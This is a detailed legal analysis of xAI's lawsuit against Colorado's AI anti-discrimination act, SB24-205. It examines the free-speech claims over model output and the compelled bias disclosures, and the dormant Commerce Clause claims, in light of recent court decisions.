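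A defender of the act can reply that it applied to certain kinds of decisions, as housing and employment laws do. The duty would have covered a bare number used to decide someone's mortgage application, but not an essay by Grok about mortgages. The Supreme Court also rejected the idea, in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), that a rule is based on content whenever an official has to read a sign to apply it.

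xAI makes its case look stronger by changing the definition a little. It describes algorithmic discrimination as "outputs" that produce unlawful treatment or impact, whereas the act referred to the *use* of a system that had such a result. The same score might be lawful for one lender, which can show that it predicts default, and unlawful for another, which cannot. On the other hand, the act's definition of a substantial factor did mention generating "content", and xAI can fairly say that the legislature had output in mind.

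xAI bases its viewpoint argument on the law's diversity exception, which it says shows that Colorado prohibited only what it considered the wrong kind of disparate impact. *Chiles* gives this some support, because the conversion-therapy ban also expressly allowed what the state favoured. Whether the law discriminates by viewpoint or only by content matters a great deal. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a separate opinion in *Chiles* that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, because the Supreme Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when there was no real danger that the government was suppressing ideas. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her opinion.

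The exception in Colorado's counselling law let counsellors express one view of a client's identity, while the law forbade them to act on the opposite view in what they said. The diversity exception depended on why a company offered or used a system, not on the opinions the system expressed. The act would have treated a model that argued against diversity programmes the same as one that argued for them. Laws against discrimination often depend on a person's purpose. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), which xAI cites on viewpoint discrimination, gives Title VII as an example of a law that regulates conduct but can incidentally apply to words.

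xAI says the act would compel it to build Colorado's distinction between good and bad discrimination into Grok. But nobody had to use the exception. A developer that objected to every kind of preference could have tried to prevent unlawful discrimination across the board and ignored the exception altogether.

Winning on the diversity exception might also gain xAI little. xAI quotes *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), in which political groups challenged a federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The ban exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. The Supreme Court found the exemption unconstitutional but struck out only the exemption, so the groups still could not make their calls. A judge who objected to the diversity exception could likewise strike it out and leave the duty of care in force.

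### Could the act survive strict scrutiny?

If strict scrutiny applied, Colorado would probably lose. The Supreme Court has recognised a compelling interest in ending discrimination, but the state would also have to show that no less restrictive law would serve that interest.

xAI says that the act was over-inclusive because it targeted "raw statistical imbalances" without any intent to discriminate. That is unfair to the text, since an imbalance that a company can justify is generally not unlawful. xAI has a better point about minor uses. Its examples include writing interview questions and summarising writing samples, though the first is doubtful. In quoting the relevant clause, xAI leaves out the requirement that the content itself concern a consumer, and a standard list of questions for every candidate concerns none of them in particular. A summary of one candidate's writing does, and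 the duty may have applied even if the summary made little difference.

The complaint also calls the act under-inclusive, because the diversity exception "blesses the very thing it supposedly condemns". States may address only part of a problem, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), but courts become suspicious when an exception undermines the state's stated aim. Colorado could argue that inviting more people to apply helps end discrimination. That argument is persuasive for outreach, but much less so if the exception also covers preferences in the final selection.

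xAI's remaining objection is that other laws already do the job. xAI lists the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Colorado's own Anti-Discrimination Act, and describes them as laws against intentional discrimination. That description is incomplete, because Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also cover disparate impact. The correction does not wholly favour Colorado, though. The more firmly the state insists that SB24-205 forbade nothing new, the harder it becomes to explain why developers needed another law.

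Colorado could answer that the older laws mostly apply after the harm is done. This is a sensible reason for a preventive duty, but it might not satisfy strict scrutiny, since the state could instead have made developers liable only for proven discrimination. Colorado would have a real chance under intermediate scrutiny and would almost certainly win under the rational-basis test.

### A political question and a list of applicants

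SB24-205's duty of care did not apply to Grok's answer when a user asks whether affirmative action has done more good than harm. That answer resembles a newspaper column because xAI's instructions influence its tone and choice of sources, the user wants to read it, and nobody loses a job because of it. If Colorado ordered xAI to make Grok defend affirmative action, xAI would have an excellent First Amendment claim.

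xAI tries to connect the two by pointing out that its chatbot and its business products run on the same general-purpose system. A correction made for employers might therefore alter what everybody else reads. This would be a serious burden on speech, but xAI could often have confined the correction to its hiring products.

Suppose a hospital asks Grok to score 300 applicants for nursing posts out of 100, and interviews the top 30. Grok takes eight points off for nursing degrees from the Philippines, although they are equivalent to American ones, and most Filipino applicants drop out of the top 30. If a manager had deducted those points, the hospital could hardly have defended itself by calling the deduction speech. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), a law firm argued that applying Title VII to its choice of partners would infringe its rights of expression and association, and the Supreme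 Court rejected the argument. It would be odd if the hospital's deduction gained protection because software made it.

Courts drew a similar distinction in older cases about dangerous books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not liable. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated like the charts. Grok's answer on affirmative action is like the book, while the hospital uses its scores more like a compass.

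xAI would reply that it did not reject anyone, and that a view of what makes a good nurse is an opinion. Grok might well give reasons along with the score, such as "limited experience in acute care", and these would read like a reference letter. But employment agencies also deal in opinions about candidates and leave the final choice to the employer, and Title VII has covered them from the start.

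The act's limits also create a problem for xAI. To show that the law covered Grok, xAI relies on customers that use the model for decisions about people's health care, loans and housing. Under *Chiles*, a judge must ask what a law does in the case at hand, which here means its effect on these uses. Those uses are much more like the hospital's scores than like Grok's political opinions, which make up most of the complaint's examples of expression.

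## Can a state make AI developers disclose how they test for bias?

SB24-205 required developers to provide documents to deployers, post a statement on their websites and report to the Attorney General, even if they left their models unchanged. In Count II, xAI argues that these duties forced it to speak about how it looks for bias and reduces it. This claim does not depend on whether a chatbot's answers are speech, because xAI's own staff would have written the documents. Colorado could hardly deny that the First Amendment applies to those documents, and the dispute is over which test the state must pass.

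### When the state requires true statements

The Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) that a law can burden free speech even if it only makes people tell the truth. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court held that making people say what they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, and that laws that do this normally face strict scrutiny.

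xAI's other main authority is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*. California required clinics that try to dissuade women from having abortions to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the notice was probably unconstitutional. It did not have to decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because it thought the notice would fail even the intermediate test. It also said that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

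That reservation goes back to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in commercial speech if they are reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this lenient test survive, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

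If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, courts generally review rules on commercial speech under *Central Hudson* (1980), an intermediate scrutiny test that requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and restrict or compel no more speech than necessary. Colorado could therefore lose the argument about *Zauderer* and still win on Count II, but only if a court accepts that the disclosures are commercial speech.

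### Why xAI says the lenient test does not apply

The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. xAI argues that a description of how a company tests for bias does not propose one. In close cases, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, also considers whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a specific product and comes from a speaker with an economic motive. xAI argues that such a description meets none of these criteria.

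The first answer is right, but the second is hard to reconcile with the act, which required the documents for deployers to describe a particular high-risk system, its limits and its tests. xAI also weakens the third by pointing out that many AI laboratories already publish reports on bias without any legal duty, and it cites its own model cards for two versions of Grok. Companies presumably publish such reports partly because customers want to read them.

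xAI's next objection is to the act's vocabulary. To describe how it reduced the risk of "algorithmic discrimination", it would have to apply a definition that leaves out efforts to increase diversity, and xAI rejects that definition. A defender of the act can reply that using a legal term in a report does not amount to endorsing it. People who file tax returns apply the government's definition of income, whatever they think of it. Nothing in the act stopped xAI from adding that it considered Colorado's definition wrong.

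But xAI also says that the subject is controversial, since scholars disagree about how to measure bias and what to do about it. Courts have not settled how much disagreement makes a subject controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's notice about mobile phone radiation. People disagreed about the danger, but the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. The same court has since rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

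xAI's third reason is that the disclosures call for judgement. The mortgage software described earlier shows how far this is true. "The model gives lower scores to people with short American credit records" is a fact about the product. "Recent immigrants tend to score lower as a result" is also a fact, and a test can check it. "This creates a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination" is a prediction about the law, because it depends on whether a lender could justify the difference. SB24-205 asked for statements of all these kinds. Sokhansanj and Arnold think that laws requiring facts, such as the sources of training data, are on firmer ground than laws requiring assessments of possible bias.

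Finally, xAI contends that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct misleading advertising. The Supreme Court has never applied it to anything else, but appeals courts have, and xAI's own list of acceptable disclosures includes three examples: the country of origin on meat, calorie counts in restaurants, and instructions for disposing of products safely. Sokhansanj and Arnold call xAI's narrow reading a minority position. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Wenger* (2005) does not resolve the question because it concerned only deception. It upheld the conviction of a stock promoter who had not told his radio audience that a company was paying him.

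If a court adopted xAI's reading, the consequences would extend well beyond AI. Listed companies must describe the main risks to their business. Manufacturers must tell a federal commission when they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect. Mortgage lenders must report the race and sex of applicants and whether they got a loan. The first two duties involve judgement, much as SB24-205 did. These laws are old and familiar, which does not prove they are constitutional, and few companies have challenged them on this ground. But a judge would want to know how they could survive under xAI's rule. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warns that xAI's theory would also call many proposed AI transparency requirements into question.

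### Could Colorado have tested Grok itself?

xAI suggests two less restrictive measures, either of which could defeat the disclosure duties under strict scrutiny. The first is to do nothing, because "functionally identical information" is already available from private sources. Its examples do not bear this out. One is Anthropic's study of Claude 2.0, which says nothing about Grok. xAI's own model cards, as it describes them, measure sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. That is a useful thing to know, but it would not tell a lender whether Grok treats two equally good applicants alike.

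The other suggestion, that Colorado test the models and publish the results, is better. xAI notes that the federal government plans something similar for Chinese models, which the Commerce Department is to check for Communist Party talking points. Outsiders can test for bias. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave Grok thousands of matched job applications without xAI's help.

Outside tests have limits, however. A state laboratory could test the standard model, but not necessarily the version that a bank has set up with its own instructions and data. It could not see what xAI's training data contained or which problems xAI had already found, and it would have to repeat its tests for each new release. These are good reasons to ask the developer, and they might well satisfy *Central Hudson*. But a Colorado judge applying strict scrutiny has already rejected a very similar defence from Weiser's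 office.

### Two defeats for disclosure laws

In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado considered a Colorado law that required social media companies to inform users under 18 about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on health. A company could comply by showing a notice when a user had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating the notice at least every half hour. The information had to be based on peer-reviewed research or on sources that the state would compile.

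Weiser's lawyers argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial. Martínez replied that a court must look at the compelled statement itself, not the company's other business. The notices were not advertisements, did not refer to a particular product, and would, if anything, drive users away. They also required companies to give opinions on a disputed social and scientific question. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but held that the state could have paid for its own message or encouraged companies to carry it voluntarily. The state said that a warning works better at the moment of use, but Martínez noted that it had offered no evidence for this.

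Judge Martínez blocked the requirement on 6 November 2025, before it took effect. Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit, where 18 attorneys general backed the state in May 2026, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) reports. Martínez's order does not bind Chief Judge Domenico, who sits on the same court, but a decision by the Tenth Circuit would. Martínez's method could also hurt xAI, because if only the compelled statement matters, then Grok's political independence, which takes up much of the complaint, is irrelevant to Count II.

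The second defeat came in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). X, Elon Musk's social network, challenged a California law, AB 587, that required large platforms to report to the state Attorney General twice a year. The platforms had to state whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other listed categories, provide any definitions, and report how many posts they had acted on. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that it only required companies to describe policies they already had.

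The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a platform that explains what it counts as misinformation reveals an opinion on a contested political question, even if that opinion is already in its rulebook. California had called the law a transparency measure, but the judges asked, "transparency into what?" and compared it to a law making platforms disclose their managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want that information, they reasoned, but that would not make it commercial speech. California did not argue that the reporting requirement could survive strict scrutiny. The state settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

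*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts this approach with signals from the Supreme Court that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could require platforms to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce those terms. It also acknowledged that product warnings can be commercial speech, because they inform a buyer about an actual or potential purchase.

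The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, from the same year, may be closer to SB24-205 than either of these. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children, plan how to reduce them, and give the reports to the Attorney General on request. Apart from the subject, Colorado's requirements for AI companies were much the same. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the California requirement, mainly because businesses had to give opinions on which online content might harm children, and so act as censors for the state. The similarity between the two laws would worry Colorado's lawyers, but they could distinguish the case because a company that reports the error rates of its lending software does not judge anyone's speech.

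### xAI's case against California

xAI had already tried a claim like Count II once before it sued Colorado. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. These include the sources, the approximate size, any copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned the data. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of a federal district court in southern California, refused a preliminary injunction.

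*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Bernal's reasoning on speech. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, although they proposed no transaction, because they help people decide which model to use. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too far from misleading advertising to apply *Zauderer*, so he turned to *Central Hudson*.

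He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such a summary. He also thought that evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win, as an injunction requires.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed because it lacked detail. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), a report on a marketing news site. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general, and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".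 The claim was probably also weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as LawAI notes, and because xAI had posted a brief one itself the day after it sued.

xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the court, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions both as consumers and as citizens. The support is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal on 18 November, and ten days later there was still no decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

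Bernal's broad idea of commercial speech helps Colorado, because a business choosing software for hiring or lending has at least as much use for information about it as a person choosing a chatbot. In Count II, xAI cites *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Weiser* but not Bernal's ruling, which was five weeks old when xAI sued.

Bernal's view of the California law's purpose helps Colorado much less. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence models' output by rooting out biased data. Bernal answered that the talk of bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute concerned bias or models' output. A judge could not say the same of SB24-205, because its disclosures were about bias throughout and accompanied a duty to reduce it.

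The trade-secret ruling hardly matters in Colorado, because SB24-205 let developers withhold trade secrets and xAI brings no trade-secret claim there. Bernal's warning about evidence is more relevant, because in Count II xAI does not mention any test it has run for hiring or lending bias, or say what it would have had to write about Grok. Bernal wanted that sort of detail before he would grant an injunction.

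### Customers, the public and the Attorney General

xAI attacks the disclosures together, but a court could treat them differently according to who would have received them.

Colorado's position is strongest on the documents for deployers, which covered how a business should use the product it was buying and where that product might fail. Even under *X Corp.*, these look like information about a transaction, and a court could compare them to the manual for an industrial machine. The training data summary, known limitations and test results are mostly facts. The forecast of discrimination risks is the vulnerable part, but a judge who objected to it could strike it and leave the rest. A developer would probably have had to tell large customers much of this anyway, since few banks would buy a scoring model without asking how it performs.

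The public statement is harder to classify. Like California's summaries, it would have appeared on a website where potential customers could read it, and Bernal's reasoning would cover it. But it concerned how a developer "manages" the risk of discrimination across types of system, not the properties of one product, and people who would never buy anything could read it too. xAI can fairly say that the state wanted it to explain itself to the public on a divisive subject. The burden would have been light, though, because a developer might have complied with a few dry sentences about its tests and its advice to customers.

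Reports to the Attorney General are different again, because the government often needs information from companies in order to regulate them. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court did not object to North Carolina requiring fundraisers to file financial forms with the state, and it suggested that the state publish them. Bernal also distinguished public statements from reports to the government, according to PPC Land. He drew on a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. But the court applied strict scrutiny in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, even though the reports in those cases also went to an Attorney General.

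SB24-205 had two duties of this kind. Under the first, the Attorney General could have demanded a developer's documents and received, in confidence, copies of what its customers already had. It is hard to see how this could be unconstitutional if requiring the original documents was not. The second, a duty to give warning within 90 days, is more open to challenge. It began when a developer found that its system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful, so a company might feel that it was confessing. But the act required it to disclose only the risks. It could have reported that its model approved one group 10 percentage points less often than another and left the state to decide whether that was unlawful.

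## Did the law regulate business outside Colorado?

Counts III and IV have nothing to do with speech, and a company selling any other product could bring the same kinds of claims. SB24-205 protected Colorado residents and did not require them to be in the state when a company made a decision about them. In Count III, xAI argues that the act therefore governed dealings that took place entirely in other states. Count IV concerns the burden the act would have placed on the national market.

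### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not unduly restrict that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids protectionism, such as taxing out-of-state milk to shield local dairy farmers.

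xAI does not accuse Colorado of protectionism. It does point out that neither it nor Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has its headquarters in Colorado, but that alone would not show discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running petrol stations, although Maryland had no refiners of its own.

The Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Colorado court, listed two other grounds in *Quik Payday, Inc. v. Stork* (Judge Hartz, 2008): a law may control commerce that occurs entirely outside the state, or it may burden interstate commerce too heavily for the good it does. Count III uses the first ground and Count IV the second. The Tenth Circuit's *Green Room LLC v. State of Wyoming* (2025), also by Hartz, mentions only discrimination and excessive burden. The court did not decide that case on control of outside commerce, so the omission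 doesn't abolish the ground, but it doesn't help xAI either.

### What the pork case left standing

California's Proposition 12 banned in-state sales of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, even if the farm was in another state, as most were. The pork industry argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected that rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) says the decision narrowed the doctrine, while the law professor Brannon Denning (2023) argues that reports of the doctrine's decline were exaggerated.

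*Ross* weakens part of Count III. xAI relies on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) to argue that states are generally barred from controlling commerce outside their borders. *Healy* concerned a Connecticut law that tied beer prices to those in neighbouring states. But the Court in *Ross* explained *Healy* and similar cases as decisions about protectionism.

xAI has more use for the first footnote in *Ross*, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. It concerns *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a case about an Illinois law that could block a takeover bid even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. According to the footnote, Illinois was directly regulating deals made in other states by people with "no connection" to Illinois. Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

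The Court left unclear whether direct regulation of that kind is always unconstitutional. As The Volokh Conspiracy observes, the footnote moves the problem from the dormant Commerce Clause to the "horizontal separation of powers", the rules that keep each state within its own territory. xAI therefore bases Count III on both doctrines, as well as on the Due Process Clause, the Tenth Amendment and the equal sovereignty of the states.

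The words "no connection" are a problem for xAI. SB24-205 applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI alleges that it has many registered users there, so the footnote, read literally, does not describe xAI. xAI can answer that the transaction itself must be connected to Colorado. Otherwise, Colorado law could apply to every contract a company signed in Ohio just because the company had one customer in Denver. xAI's reading is more sensible, but the footnote doesn't settle the question.

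### A Colorado patient in another state

xAI illustrates Count III with a health-care company that has no office in Colorado and is neither incorporated nor based there. The company signs a contract for Grok. A Colorado resident who is travelling visits one of its clinics, and the clinic uses Grok to make a medical decision. xAI maintains that a single such decision would expose it to liability.

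Suppose a clinic in Utah uses Grok to rank patients for urgent scans, and Grok tends to rank people who speak little English lower. One patient is a skier from Denver who speaks little English. Under the act's wording, xAI is a developer, the decision concerns health care, and the skier is a consumer because she lives in Colorado. The duty of care therefore seems to apply, even though everything happened in Utah.

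The law does not apply quite as xAI describes, however. If the clinic did no business in Colorado, it would not be a deployer, so it would owe the skier no notice or appeal, and xAI would not owe the clinic any documents. One decision would also not be enough to make xAI liable, because the Attorney General would still have to show that xAI had not used reasonable care. If a Denver hospital used the same product, xAI would already owe that care because of the hospital. xAI would then have little extra work to do for the skier, though it might face an added penalty.

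Colorado would struggle to justify that penalty. xAI cites *Home Insurance v. Dick* (1930), in which the Supreme Court held that Texas could not apply its own law to an insurance policy issued in Mexico on a boat in Mexican waters. The man claiming under the policy had his permanent home in Texas, but the Court gave that no weight because he had been in Mexico throughout.

In *Watson v. Employers Liability* (1954), which xAI also cites, the Court ruled for the state. A hair product had injured a woman in Louisiana, and the Court let Louisiana override a term in an insurance contract made in another state. The skier's case resembles *Dick*. It would look more like *Watson* if she had instead been at her flat in Denver when she applied for a loan, and a lender in Ohio had used Grok to refuse her.

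xAI makes the same complaint about the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, since a Coloradan might open Grok in a Chicago hotel. This is a minor burden. xAI could show one line of text to everybody, and the act required no notice where the fact was obvious.

### The bullion dealer in Las Vegas

xAI's closest precedent concerns gold and silver. Minnesota required bullion dealers to register and post a bond once they had made $25,000 of "Minnesota transactions" in a year, and the definition included any sale to a consumer who lived in Minnesota. Judge Grasz (2022), in *Thomas Styczinski v. Grace Arnold*, gave the example of a dealer who makes one $25,000 sale in Las Vegas to a visitor from Minnesota. If the dealer did not register within 45 days, it would be a crime to sell to another Minnesotan, even in Las Vegas. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota,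 held that this was unconstitutional.

Colorado's definition of a consumer has the same weakness. But unlike SB24-205, the Minnesota law could apply to a dealer who had never done business in the state, and it required dealers to seek official approval before trading. *Styczinski* also came eight months before *Ross* and relied heavily on *Healy*. Its result may still stand, because the Las Vegas example involves direct regulation rather than a side effect.

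The Eighth Circuit has used the principle again since *Ross*. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, Judge Kobes (2025) considered a Minnesota law against price gouging by drug manufacturers. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* explains that manufacturers were liable if their drugs ended up in Minnesota, even if they had done everything they could to prevent it. The trial judge barred the state from enforcing the law against out-of-state manufacturers that sold to out-of-state intermediaries, and the Eighth Circuit agreed. Minnesota could still enforce the law against manufacturers that sent drugs there directly.

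This is probably xAI's best recent authority. When xAI sells Grok to the Ohio lender, it too sells to an out-of-state intermediary, even if some of the loans go to Denver. Colorado could reply that its act required less, because a developer that had done everything in its power to prevent discrimination would have taken reasonable care. Neither Eighth Circuit decision binds a judge in Colorado.

### Would a narrower reading of "consumer" solve the problem?

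*Quik Payday* does bind that judge, and it suggests a possible defence for the state. A Utah company without a Kansas licence had made 3,079 short-term loans over the internet to 972 people with Kansas addresses. It argued that Kansas law would apply to a Kansan who took out a loan on an office computer in Missouri. Kansas officials answered that they would not apply the law to anyone who was outside Kansas at the time. Hartz adopted their reading, because a federal court must consider any narrower interpretation that the enforcing agency offers. He added that the company had not shown that any loan took place wholly outside Kansas, and that it could have asked its customers where they were.

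Weiser could likewise have said that "consumer" meant a resident who was in Colorado when the decision was made about them. Kansas had stronger textual support for its reading, because its statute required the lender to solicit the customer "in this state", whereas the Colorado General Assembly defined a consumer by residence alone. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court objected to Colorado's late reinterpretation partly because it made some of the statute's words superfluous. The narrower reading of "consumer" would not have that effect on the act.

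A recent Tenth Circuit decision also supports letting state courts interpret a state law first. In *Green Room*, hemp sellers argued that a Wyoming ban would stop people from carrying certain hemp products through the state. The court refused to read the ban that way before Wyoming's courts had had a chance to interpret it.

A rule based on location would also be easier for online companies to follow, because an internet connection may reveal that a user is in Utah but not that she lives in Denver. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in.

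The choice of reading matters in only one of these four situations:

| Who uses Grok, and on whom? | Duty of care as written | If a consumer must be in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Denver hospital, Denver patient | Applies | Applies |
| Ohio lender, applicant at home in Denver | Applies | Applies |
| Utah clinic, visiting skier from Denver | Applies | Does not apply |
| Utah clinic, Utah patient | Does not apply | Does not apply |

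The narrower reading would therefore eliminate xAI's own example and most of Count III. xAI could still use the drug-pricing case to challenge the second row, but the refusal in that row affects someone in Colorado, and *Watson* supports the state.

Even if a judge rejected the narrower reading, xAI might not win much. After the first bullion ruling, the trial judge struck the invalid parts of the definition and kept the rest of the Minnesota law. Judge Grasz (2025), in *Styczinski v. Arnold*, upheld that, so dealers still had to register for sales with at least one party in Minnesota. Colorado's rules on partly invalid laws would govern here, but a court could similarly bar Weiser from enforcing the act for decisions about people outside the state and let him enforce it for everyone else.

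### One product for the whole country

xAI's two claims are easiest to confuse in the last row of the table. The act did not protect the Utah patient or impose any duty on xAI towards him. He might still get a different Grok, because xAI might find it cheaper to change one national product than to keep a separate one for Colorado. In Count IV, xAI alleges that it would have to alter its products nationwide and argues that this burdens commerce.

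That is an effect of the act on xAI's business decisions, not regulation of the Utah clinic. The pork producers similarly complained that a farmer who supplies several states may rebuild every barn because it costs too much to track which pigs go to California. The Supreme Court did not treat this as direct regulation of farms in Iowa. Companies that choose to sell in a state must normally obey its laws, and they can decide whether to make a special version for it.

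The Tenth Circuit expected companies to do some of this sorting long before the internet. *Aldens v. Ryan* (1978), which Hartz followed in *Quik Payday*, concerned an Illinois catalogue company that sold on credit to people in Oklahoma. Oklahoma's cap on interest would have cost the company about $160,500 a year in lost charges and special processing, roughly 7% of its $2.25 million in sales there. The court held that giving Oklahoma customers separate contracts was not unreasonable in "the era of computers".

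xAI already sells to consumers and businesses on different terms, so it could presumably offer Colorado employers and lenders their own terms or system prompt. xAI could not tell from its customer list which of the Ohio lender's applicants live in Colorado, but the lender knows, and a contract could require it to use the Colorado settings for those applicants. Separate treatment would be much more expensive if retraining the model were the only adequate fix, because xAI would then have to maintain two models.

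### Does the burden outweigh the benefit?

The test for Count IV comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which held that a law that treats local and outside firms alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its supposed local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona melons. The grower already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a plant in Arizona for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled that promoting the reputation of Arizona's melons did not justify that expense.

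The challenger has to prove that the law's burden on interstate commerce is excessive relative to its local benefit. The hemp sellers in *Green Room* lost partly because they asserted a substantial burden but never weighed it against Wyoming's reasons for its law. xAI, by contrast, argues all four factors that the Tenth Circuit uses: the local benefit, the burden, the balance between them, and whether a law with less effect on interstate commerce would work as well.

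Airlines, whose staff regularly cross state lines, have recently raised constitutional challenges to Colorado's employment laws in the federal court there. In April 2026, a judge rejected Southwest's argument that the dormant Commerce Clause barred a flight attendant's claim under Colorado wage law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a brief court notice. *Colo. Must Face Bulk Of Airline Group's Sick Leave Challenge* (Freedman, 2024) reported that a judge on the same court let most of an airline association's suit over sick leave go ahead in 2024. xAI appears to cite that ruling for the *Pike* test, and the initials in the case number suggest that the judge was Domenico, who has xAI's case.

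The burdens xAI lists are the regulation of out-of-state transactions, nationwide changes to Grok and, if needed, the cost of retraining. It puts no figure on any of them. xAI would have to show that the act made AI more expensive, worse or scarcer across the country. Its own costs are not the right measure, because the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market rather than particular firms.

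The pork producers lost in *Ross*, but five justices thought they had adequately alleged a substantial burden, partly because the costs would fall on pork sold in every state. An allegation by xAI that Colorado would force changes to a single national model might therefore survive an early motion to dismiss.

The producers lost because one of the five, Justice Barrett, also agreed with Justices Gorsuch and Thomas that a court cannot weigh money against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs. xAI's case has the same difficulty, because a judge would have to compare an engineering budget with a fairer chance of getting a mortgage, which have no common unit. But the Tenth Circuit counted six justices who wanted to keep the *Pike* test, so a Colorado judge would have to attempt the comparison.

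xAI calls the law's local benefit speculative, because the legislature made no findings and cited no evidence that AI systems discriminate. But *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits and does not require legislators to write them into the statute. Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess a state's reasons when a law concerns safety. Lending discrimination is not quite a safety issue, so Colorado would be wise to bring evidence, and could start with the studies of biased models that xAI itself cites.

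xAI adds that Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and other statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. This is nearer the truth than its description of them in Count I, but it reduces the burden along with the benefit. If xAI's customers already had to avoid those outcomes, helping them to do so was a smaller imposition than xAI suggests. What the act added was mainly a duty on developers and a good deal of paperwork.

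To show that the burden is excessive, xAI quotes White House documents on AI's importance to the economy and national security. Those passages are about the value of AI as a whole, but under *Pike* a court weighs the burden of one state's law. In the same documents, the White House also warns against fifty different sets of rules. Congress could replace those rules with a single national law, but xAI acknowledges that no bill to do so had passed when it sued.

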